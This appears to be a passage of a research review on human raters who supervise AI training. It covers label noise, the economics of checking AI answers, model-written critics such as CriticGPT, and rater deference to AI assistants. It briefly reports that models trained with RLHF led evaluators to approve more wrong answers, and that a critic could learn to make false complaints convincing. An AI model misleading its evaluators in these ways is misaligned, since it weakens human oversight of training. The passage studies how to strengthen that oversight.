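Random flips are also a milder test than errors that many raters share, which training can amplify. Real instability may not be random. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated potentially harmful requests 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

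### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Flipping the clear pairs left most of the reward signal intact, while flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model disagreed with the original on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were flipped, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were. If this is right, labeling errors do the most damage on pairs where annotators are least sure of their choice.

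The result is surprising because flipped labels should matter least on close pairs. If 55% of raters prefer one answer, a flipped label is only slightly less typical than a correct one, but if 95% prefer it, a flipped label is strong evidence for the wrong order.

Earlier work on the same dataset also supports the opposite conclusion. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models and ranked the pairs by how far, on average, the models scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. They then trained new models, each on one tenth of the ranked data. Models trained on pairs with a difference near zero did no better than guessing. In the lowest fifth, the ten original models mostly favored the answer that annotators had rejected, and flipping those labels improved the results. *RLTHF* (2025) likewise flipped the 25% of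 labels that a reward model disagreed with, and a language model trained on the altered data improved more than one trained on the original labels.

The studies may have measured closeness differently, and Wu does not explain how the score differences were calculated. A low difference could mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that the recorded label is probably wrong. But evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that flipping labels on nearly equal answers should do little harm and flipping wrong labels should help, so neither would explain the damage. An experimenter could look for the cause by ranking the pairs with Wang's method and repeating the selective flips on Wu's two models.

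## Pay, time limits and the cost of checking

Wu's annotators seemed to care little about many of their choices, and pay may be part of the reason. Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so every extra minute they spend on one lowers their hourly income. Some raters may therefore be satisficing, or settling for a good-enough verdict because further checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

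A rater who skips a check for this reason still fits the definition of automation bias but needs a different remedy, because a warning won't help someone who already knows the risk and has decided it is worth taking.

### When a check pays for itself

Checking an answer pays the rater when

g × e × d × L > w × t.

The left side is the expected gain from checking. The developer audits an answer with probability g, the answer is wrong with probability e, and checking reveals the error with probability d. L is what the rater loses if an audit finds that they accepted an error. On the right, w is what the rater could earn per minute by moving on, and t is the number of minutes checking takes.

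Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, checking finds 70% of the errors, and the developer audits 5% of answers and charges the rater $5 for each missed error. If the rater earns 25 cents a minute and takes six minutes to check an answer, checking saves an average of 1.75 cents in penalties but costs $1.50 in earnings. The rater would come out ahead only if checking took about four seconds or less. If the developer audited every answer, the average saving would still be only 35 cents. At the 5% audit rate, the penalty would have to exceed about $429, or 29 hours of the rater's earnings, to make a six-minute check worthwhile. A rater could lose that much by being dismissed from a steady job, but not by going unpaid for one task.

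At these rates, checking 14 answers catches one error on average and costs about $21 of the rater's time. If a wrong label does more than $21 worth of damage to the next model, the developer would want the rater to check, but the rater has no reason to.

The formula fits raters who earn a fixed amount per task. Raters paid by the hour are also paid for the time they spend checking, so they lose little by checking unless the employer sets a time limit or drops slow workers, though they may still find it tedious. Raters also have to guess how often the model is wrong and how often anyone audits them, and many take some pride in their work.

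### Why a better model makes checking pay less

If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a check takes just as long, but the expected gain from it falls to less than a fifth of a cent. The loss needed to make checking worthwhile rises from $429 to about $4,300. The real increase may be larger. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites earlier research in which human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare errors, which would reduce the expected gain further.

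When a model improves, raters could check so much less that just as many errors get through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, predicts this for workers who judge the model's error rate correctly. Suppose that every two minutes of checking halves the remaining errors, and that further checking is no longer worth a worker's time once only 2.5% of answers still contain an unnoticed error. The worker will spend four minutes on each answer if the model is wrong 10% of the time and two minutes if it is wrong 5% of the time, so 2.5% of answers end up with an unnoticed error in both cases. Fewer errors get through only when the model's own error rate falls below 2.5% and the worker stops checking altogether.

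A developer could try to restore raters' incentive to check by paying for accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the expected payment this requires grows without limit as the model's error rate, e, approaches zero. In the simplest schemes, it grows at least in proportion to 1/e, though more elaborate schemes may slow the growth. The proof covers random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other raters. It assumes that pay can't be negative, so a developer can't deduct more than it has promised.

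The proof also covers known-answer items, the usual way to audit raters. These are tasks the developer already has a gold label for, mixed in with ordinary work so that raters can't recognize them. If the developer picks them at random, a rater who accepts every suggestion from the model will do as well on them as the model does.

In Yin and colleagues' solution, the developer deliberately shows a wrong AI answer on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the developer plants rather than on how many the model makes. The table applies this to the six-minute check, with planted errors on 10% of tasks and a bonus of $21.43 for each one corrected.

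| Model's error rate | Average bonus per answer if every correct verdict earns one | Average bonus per answer if only planted errors earn one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $21 | $1.50 |
| 5% | $42 | $1.50 |
| 1% | $214 | $1.50 |

The first scheme is expensive because it mostly rewards raters for accepting answers that were right anyway. With planted errors, the developer pays about what the rater's time is worth.

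If raters only mark answers right or wrong, the scheme needs a safeguard, because someone who rejected every answer would collect every bonus, or $2.14 per answer, without reading any. Yin and colleagues avoid this by requiring raters to supply the correct output, but a developer could also deduct money for rejecting right answers. Planted errors must also resemble real ones, or raters will learn to look only for planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the model's past mistakes. They tested the scheme only on simulated annotators who respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes.

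### An experiment with 2,784 annotators

Real annotators may not respond to effort and pay so predictably. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person reviewed ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Typically, they read what a company's emissions were "according to the AI" and judged whether this was correct, with the table and the rules for reading it on the same screen. The researchers wrote the AI suggestions, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

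The researchers varied three factors independently, which produced eight groups, and measured performance on the last seven tables. Four of the suggestions for those tables were wrong.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether annotators who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct value | With the requirement, fewer rejections, more missed errors and fewer false alarms. Accuracy was 68% with it and 66% without it |
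| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Whether the most accurate 10% of annotators would receive a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful difference |

Entering a value takes effort, so the first result is consistent with satisficing. But the requirement added work to rejecting a suggestion, not to checking it. It discouraged annotators from rejecting right suggestions as well as wrong ones, and it made no difference to accuracy once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Some annotators may have noticed an error but not reported it, to avoid the extra work. Others may have looked for the correct value and found that the suggestion was right. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them.

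The bonus was too small to test the theory. The average annotator could expect to win 7.5 pence on top of a fixed payment of £1.95. The tables took about nine minutes in all, so annotators earned roughly 20 pence a minute. Even someone certain to win the bonus would have earned less per minute by spending more than about 20 extra seconds on each table. A satisficer would have ignored the bonus, but so would someone already trying as hard as they could, which is another explanation Beck and colleagues offer.

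The lack of an effect from early errors is harder to explain by satisficing. Three wrong suggestions in a row should make an annotator expect more errors and check more. Participants in the life-support simulation did check more thoroughly after an early failure. But Beck's annotators received no feedback, so only those who noticed the early errors had a reason to change their behavior.

A week earlier, about 1,200 of the annotators had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those with more favorable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Satisficing could explain this if people who like AI also expect it to make fewer mistakes. The survey had no question about how often they thought the suggestions would be wrong.

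Many of the mistakes had little to do with effort. Annotators caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Assuming each of the four wrong suggestions was of a different kind, annotators missed about a third of them, and more than half of those misses involved the reporting rules. The study had no group working without suggestions, so it is not known how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

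### Easier checks and larger rewards

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) more directly varied how much effort checking took in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, drawn on the maze or written as a list of directions. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

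Participants who saw only a suggested exit accepted more wrong exits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Adding a drawn route made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes, but it reduced acceptance of wrong exits in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took the most work. Written directions, which are tedious to trace, were no better than no explanation.

The table gives the main estimates for the largest mazes. The last column assumes that these estimates are differences in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes, and that people would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions.

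| Change | Estimated reduction (95% interval) | Wrong suggestions accepted, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn route instead of none, first experiment | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| Drawn route instead of none, bonus experiment | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 8% |
| Drawn route instead of written directions | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| Bonus of $0.50 per correct maze instead of $0.01 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

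Making the check easier seems to have had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by 50. The cost model helps explain why. With the larger bonus, someone who caught every error would earn about 10 cents more per maze than someone who accepted everything. The basic payment was 20 cents a minute, so the extra money would pay for about half a minute of checking, compared with less than a second under the smaller bonus. Half a minute is probably enough time to follow a drawn line but not to solve a large maze.

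In an extreme version, the route turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions. This suggests that people rarely follow a machine when they know it is wrong, though the group was small. A real model can't highlight its own mistakes this way, and errors in text are rarely as obvious as a line through a wall.

Rewarding people for working independently is less reliable. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of working out their own. They accept if

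P(AI) ≥ P(self) − c / (r + p),

where P is each one's chance of being right, c is the cost of the effort, r is the reward for a right answer and p is the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs 1 penny and a right answer earns 6 pence, with no penalty, a person who would be right 80% of the time will still accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least 63%.

Holstein and colleagues then tried to compensate people for the effort of working independently. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence more if they solved the image independently. A third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence more for solving an image independently, but only if the AI's confidence was low.

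| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted without an independent attempt | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly changed how people worked but hardly affected how well they did. With the targeted bonus, people were slightly more accurate but finished fewer images, so they probably got fewer right in total. Some participants said they would solve an image independently and then entered the AI's answer. Several described doing this for the money, though matching answers alone don't prove it, since two correct answers also match. A developer who pays raters for signs of checking, such as time spent or sources opened, could likewise get those signs from raters who haven't checked.

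### What raters earn and how they work

Pay varies widely. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes outsourced workers who labeled toxic text, a different task from judging whether answers are correct. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, reports a median of $50 an hour across a large collection of job advertisements on December 5, 2026, with most offers between $35 and $150. The same board's *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that one platform advertised $300 an hour for experts in law, medicine and finance, while another advertised $24. Advertised rates don't show what people earn per hour once unpaid training and time spent waiting for work are counted.

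As pay has risen, so has the demand for expertise. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. At the median advertised rate, a six-minute check costs the company $5. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and the expert finds 70% of the errors, each error found costs about $714. Developers may therefore decide that some checks aren't worth paying for.

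Raters' working conditions can discourage careful checking even when the pay is good. The former journalist in 凤凰网's article was happy with what Mercor paid, but she had to install monitoring software first. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor soon told everyone it was over. When Mercor offered her another project, the introductory meeting began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid this job would disappear too. In the cost model, a rater who expects a project to end at any moment has less to lose from a bad audit and more to gain from finishing tasks quickly. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also lists time pressure, unpaid training and unclear evaluation criteria among the problems of data workers in the United States.

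The time companies allow for a single rating is harder to document. Mercor's rubric writers needed hours for each task, but Beck's annotators spent about 50 seconds on most tables, and Hosking's crowd workers probably spent under three minutes on each pair of answers. The last two groups would not have had time for the six-minute check in the example.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of OpenAI contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. Under the instructions, answers should be accurate, clear in style and suitably warm. A rater in a hurry can comment on style and warmth just by reading the answer, but judging accuracy may require research.

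### Raters who ask a model

A rater can also save time by giving the whole task to a language model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and an automatic classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing suits language models especially well, so the share may differ among people who rate answers.

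Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several contractors on OpenAI projects who had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Mercor told the reporter that it immediately removes anyone it catches. One contractor said that such use happened "all the time", but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common it is.

If a rater copies a model's verdict, the developer pays for human judgment and unknowingly gets AI feedback. Errors in that feedback may be hard to detect, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree even when it is wrong. A model may also miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model whose answer it is judging.

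The rules against using AI may not encourage careful checking. A rater can approve an answer with one click, but a written critique takes time, so requiring one makes it more tempting to use a chatbot. According to Cox, the reviewers who look for AI use treat very fast work as a warning sign. That gives a rater a reason to wait before submitting a verdict, but not to spend the time checking sources.

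Raters sometimes give poor ratings on purpose, rather than from haste or trust in AI. One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Choosing at random weakens the training signal, and picking the worst answer reverses it. Neither is automation bias, and better pay might not have stopped someone who objected to the work itself.

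### What the cost of checking doesn't explain

People supervising AI systems do weigh whether checking is worth the effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or the agent had repeatedly done well. But some said they had stopped paying attention without noticing, so they can't have decided that checking took too much effort. One noticed the lapse only after the AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

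Other people made the effort to check and still made mistakes. Wen and colleagues' evaluators used all their time, yet approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. In the life-support simulation, some participants opened every reading they needed but misremembered what the readings showed.

Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after researching them for about 20 minutes. If they had knowingly skipped a check, they should have remained about as unsure as before. Saving effort might explain why they stopped looking, but not why they drew the wrong conclusion from what they had found.

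Satisficing can seem to explain almost any result if researchers can guess what raters believed about the model or how tedious they found the work. A useful test has to set both in advance. For example, an experimenter could tell raters that 20% of the claims are wrong, give them the sources, and pay for every correct verdict. One group would see a model's argument for each claim, and the other would judge the same claims without it.

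If 20% of claims are wrong and a six-minute check finds 70% of the errors, a $1 reward makes the check worth an average of 14 cents, while the rater's six minutes are worth $1.50. Satisficers should then accept nearly everything, whether or not they see the model's arguments. A $20 reward makes the check worth $2.80, so both groups should check and miss about the same number of errors. If the group that sees the arguments still approves more wrong claims, the cost of checking can't explain the difference.

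The experimenter can also run a version with a quicker check by placing the decisive passage beside the claim. If the passage takes ten seconds to read, the check costs about four cents, and the $1 reward is enough to justify it. If raters still approve more wrong claims after seeing an argument, they may be deferring to the model, or the argument may have persuaded them. A third group that sees the same arguments but believes a person wrote them would help distinguish deference from persuasion.

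## Model-written critiques as help for raters

A language model can reduce the work of checking by looking for mistakes first. This model, called a critic, reads a question and an answer and writes a list of alleged faults, usually with a quoted passage for each. The rater reads the list before giving a verdict. The critic may be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. Confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is often much quicker than finding it. By contrast, the research questions that GPT-4 wrote for Recchia's participants didn't help them, and still left them to find the fault themselves.

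A critic also gives raters a separate source of advice, which they usually lack, so they can make both kinds of automation bias error that people make in a cockpit. Raters who trust the critic too much may accept a wrong answer because the critic didn't list its fault (an omission error) or reject a right answer because the critic invented a fault (a commission error).

### How developers train a critic

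In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained an early critic model to imitate criticisms that labelers had written of model-generated summaries. The model also learned to predict whether people would find a criticism valid and helpful, so it could rank its own criticisms.

Imitation works less well for faults that people rarely notice. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having contractors add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

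The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated each critique on whether it mentioned the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented faults or nitpicks, and how good it was overall. The researchers used the overall rankings to train the critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

In principle, CriticGPT could therefore learn to make false complaints sound convincing. The inserted bugs reduce this risk, because the contractor knows at least one fault that a good critique should mention. In automated tests, critics trained only on unmodified programs did much worse. But inserted bugs differ from a model's own mistakes, and CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

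Later work suggests that a model needs specific training to critique its own work well. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model solved mathematics problems and checked its own work. When training rewarded only correct answers and the right format, the model accepted 93.9% of its correct answers but flagged only 31.6% of its incorrect ones. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages, first to detect errors and then to suggest useful corrections.

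### Summaries with hidden flaws

Saunders and colleagues tested their critic by asking labelers to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long texts, with no time limit. Some labelers also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including some in which the writer deliberately hid a flaw.

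Labelers found the hidden flaw in a summary 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted labelers'. But assisted labelers made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

With assistance, labelers criticized 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had established which of these summaries were faulty. If only half were, the assisted labelers criticized at least 28 sound summaries out of every 100 summaries they rated.

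### Critics, contractors and both together

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. In the combined condition, the contractor started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them.

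Other contractors then judged the critiques. They were given a description of a known bug but not told who had written each critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did alone. The table shows the results for ChatGPT's own mistakes.

| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented faults and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
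| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

When a person and CriticGPT wrote critiques together, the person helped mainly by removing false complaints. On the same mistakes, judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors 62.8% of the time, and preferred the combined critiques to the contractors' 60.4% of the time. The margin of error on each figure is nearly five points, so neither CriticGPT's critiques nor the combined ones were clearly better than the other.

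CriticGPT also found problems in mostly non-code training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings.

Those figures don't measure how much the critiques improved anyone's judgment. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse on average. Some contractors may also have believed false complaints. To separate these effects, contractors would have had to rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

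The researchers also tested whether critics help people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running any code, which of two programs solved a difficult problem. Exactly one program in each pair passed all the tests. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many programs per problem to find suitable pairs but only one critique per program, and the critic could not spot the remaining bugs, even though raters most need help with answers like these.

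### From rating to code review

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to build such critics into its rating process, and acknowledged that raters sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing invented faults. In December 2025, however, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

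OpenAI's newer critic reviews proposed changes to software. It can search the whole project and run code, and by October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposals a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. An author may ignore a correct comment or change sound code to satisfy the critic, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. Other companies' critics are also in routine use, and *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) analyzed 54,713 comments by three coding agents in 341 software projects.

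Model critics perform less well on translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes a 2025 competition in which systems had to mark the faulty parts of translations. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match with the reference marks, the best systems scored 9% to 13% and people scored 47%.

### How many faults to report

A critic that lists more possible faults will find more real ones but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT. They generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each with a reward model, added a bonus for every passage it commented on, and kept the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favored longer critiques. They did not know which setting would produce the best ratings.

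Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of showing someone a comment:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F.

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the effort of verifying it, and F is the damage from a false alarm.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain one serious fault each. A cautious critic makes 20 comments, 12 of them correct, and a thorough critic makes 60 comments, 16 of them correct. Verifying a comment costs $1.50, and finding a real fault is worth $20. Believing a false alarm costs $10, because a right answer gets a bad rating. The rater recognizes every correct comment.

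| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults found | 12 | 16 |
| False alarms | 8 | 44 |
| Net value if the rater believes no false alarms | $210 | $230 |
| Net value if the rater believes half of them | $170 | $10 |

The thorough critic is the better choice only if the rater believes fewer than about one in 18 false alarms. The best setting therefore depends on how readily raters defer to the critic.

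Trębacz and colleagues let their AI code reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They accept more false alarms from the automatic checks used to train code-writing models, since no person has to read them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported that AI review comments were too long or complex, and 39% reported too many comments.

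### Raters who defer to the critic

Raters who are given a model-written critique may defer to it instead of to the answer. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults, and a third of the reviews started from one written by GPT-4.

GPT-4 found an average of 42% of the planted faults. Developers who started from its reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as in reviews written from scratch. If they had kept the faults GPT-4 found and still found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%.

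GPT-4 may have missed the harder faults, in which case deference would not explain the whole shortfall. But developers who started from its reviews also commented on fewer different lines of code (371, compared with 484 for those working alone) and mostly stayed close to the places it had flagged, which suggests omission errors. The experiment was small and could have missed a real benefit or harm of up to about 16 percentage points.

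The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. This is weaker evidence of deference because many of the issues were minor but not wrong, such as a suggestion to add explanatory comments to code that was already clear.

Professional translators in one study seem to have kept looking for errors themselves even when GPT-4 had already marked some. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave translators texts with GPT-4's error marks. They also replaced some passages with nonsense and left them unmarked. Translators who saw GPT-4's marks caught 71% of these passages, compared with 56% for those working without marks. Nonsense is easy to spot, though, so the result may not apply to subtle errors.

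Translators who saw GPT-4's marks found more of the damage, but they gave the damaged version a lower overall score than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for translators without the marks.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether professional translators would catch false alarms by adding fake error marks to lists the translators had to correct. On average, the translators left 12.8% of the fake marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones. One translator left 78.8%. Both averages are well above one in 18, the rate at which the thorough critic in the example stops being worthwhile. The translators didn't know where the marks came from, and the real marks on those lists were a human rater's, so their mistake wasn't specifically trusting a machine.

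In the same study, model-written error lists still improved the translators' work, as measured by agreement with human ratings that had been checked a second time. Translators marked roughly two new errors for every one already on a model's list. They may have kept searching because they had to go through short texts sentence by sentence, whereas Tufano's developers had up to several hundred lines of code.

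Noticing a critic's errors doesn't always change a rater's verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos before and after seeing a model's assessment, which sometimes contained planted errors. They recognized 44% of those errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct assessments. But they changed their own ratings about as often after a wrong assessment (21%) as after a correct one (17%).

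When many raters use the same critic, they may also share its mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small study in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. As with raters who consult the same chatbot, closer agreement doesn't show that the ratings were better. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method may favor translations by the model that also marks the errors. In their study, GPT-4 marked the errors and its own translations ranked first.

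When people can't judge a critique, a developer could ask another model to criticize it, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests. This may help if each step is easier to judge than the last, but it also gives the rater another model to trust.

### Measuring help and deference

A fair test would use real model answers, including some without faults, and gold labels from experts who had not seen the critiques. Inserted bugs are not enough because they differ from natural ones. An earlier rater had caught every natural mistake in McAleese's main comparison, so that comparison excluded the mistakes that raters overlook.

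To find the errors that a model critic misses, experts must also check answers that it passed. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed AI agents' work only if a model had flagged an error in it, so the results show how often the flags were correct but not how many errors the model missed. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) examines both. Two experts checked all 29 proof errors that a model had reported and rejected three of them. They also checked a random 18 of the 371 proofs in a category that the model considered sound. That sample is too small to rule out many missed errors. Even if all 18 proofs are correct, more than 50 of the 371 could still be faulty.

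The experimenter would then randomly assign raters to judge the answers with or without critiques, and compare both groups' verdicts with the critic's own. The comparison should cover the false positive rate and the share of correct answers accepted, since critiques may simply make raters harsher.

To measure deference, the experimenter can look separately at faults the critic missed. If raters with critiques find fewer of these faults than raters without critiques, the critic is causing omission errors. To measure commission errors, the experimenter could add invented faults to critiques of sound answers and compare how often the two groups reject those answers.

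McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve a model trained on the ratings. They say the ideal experiment would be to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, but they considered it too expensive. They also warn that critics might introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

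## Changing what raters see and the order in which they see it

A critic's list of faults gives a rater more to read and judge. A developer can also withhold information, such as an assistant's verdict, or delay it until the rater has answered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Researchers there have tested showing raters the assistant's evidence without its conclusion.

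### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters judged whether individual sentences from Google's chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied and given a verdict. The researchers ran the fact-checker up to 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

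The main results cover 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters each worked on these sentences. One group had no assistance, and each of the others saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The last figure in the middle column below is calculated from the published averages.

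| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing everything raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when the assistant was wrong. The unassisted group judged the same sentences, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. Showing only the evidence helped less when the assistant was right, but did no measurable harm when the assistant was wrong. This was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

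These figures measure deference to the assistant, which is broader than over-acceptance, because the averages combine cases where the assistant approved a false sentence with cases where it rejected a true one.

Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence figure, but no evidence or reasoning, still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the assistant was wrong. The display described 65% as low confidence, so all 280 sentences must have carried a low label. A verdict on its own also lowered accuracy on these sentences, but not significantly. Accuracy fell despite several warnings that the information could be misleading.

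Two other displays made no significant difference, whether the assistant was right or wrong. One showed only the search results, and the other showed a complete argument for each verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored these displays, which contained a lot of text.

Raters took longer with every kind of assistance than without it, and longest with search results alone. Evidence also added considerable time, perhaps because raters opened the linked pages. Across the ten groups, raters averaged about 14 sentences an hour. The cost model predicts that evidence will help if it makes checking easier, but here it may have helped by leading raters to check more.

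The best display also depends on how often the assistant is right. At the rates in the table, showing everything gives higher overall accuracy than showing evidence alone once the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences in the collection. A developer who compared displays by overall accuracy on ordinary sentences might therefore choose the one that leaves more of the assistant's errors uncorrected.

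### Bonuses and practice

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. But with the same bonus, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than unassisted raters. If they had deferred to the assistant only to save effort, the bonus should have reduced the gap. They may instead have believed that following the assistant was the surest way to reach 80%.

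Practice changed the results more. In a later round, when many raters had more experience of fact-checking, their unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the confidence figure, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An assistant that is often wrong helps better raters less, because they make fewer mistakes that it could correct and give more right answers that it could lead them to change.

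The study's most impressive result came from having the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and several people vote on each of the other 280. Combined accuracy was 89.3% when people had no assistance and 91.3% when they saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the researchers collected the evidence-assisted ratings later and let earlier participants return, so practice may also account for part of the two-point gain. In the final round, combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence.

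### Splitting the task into parts

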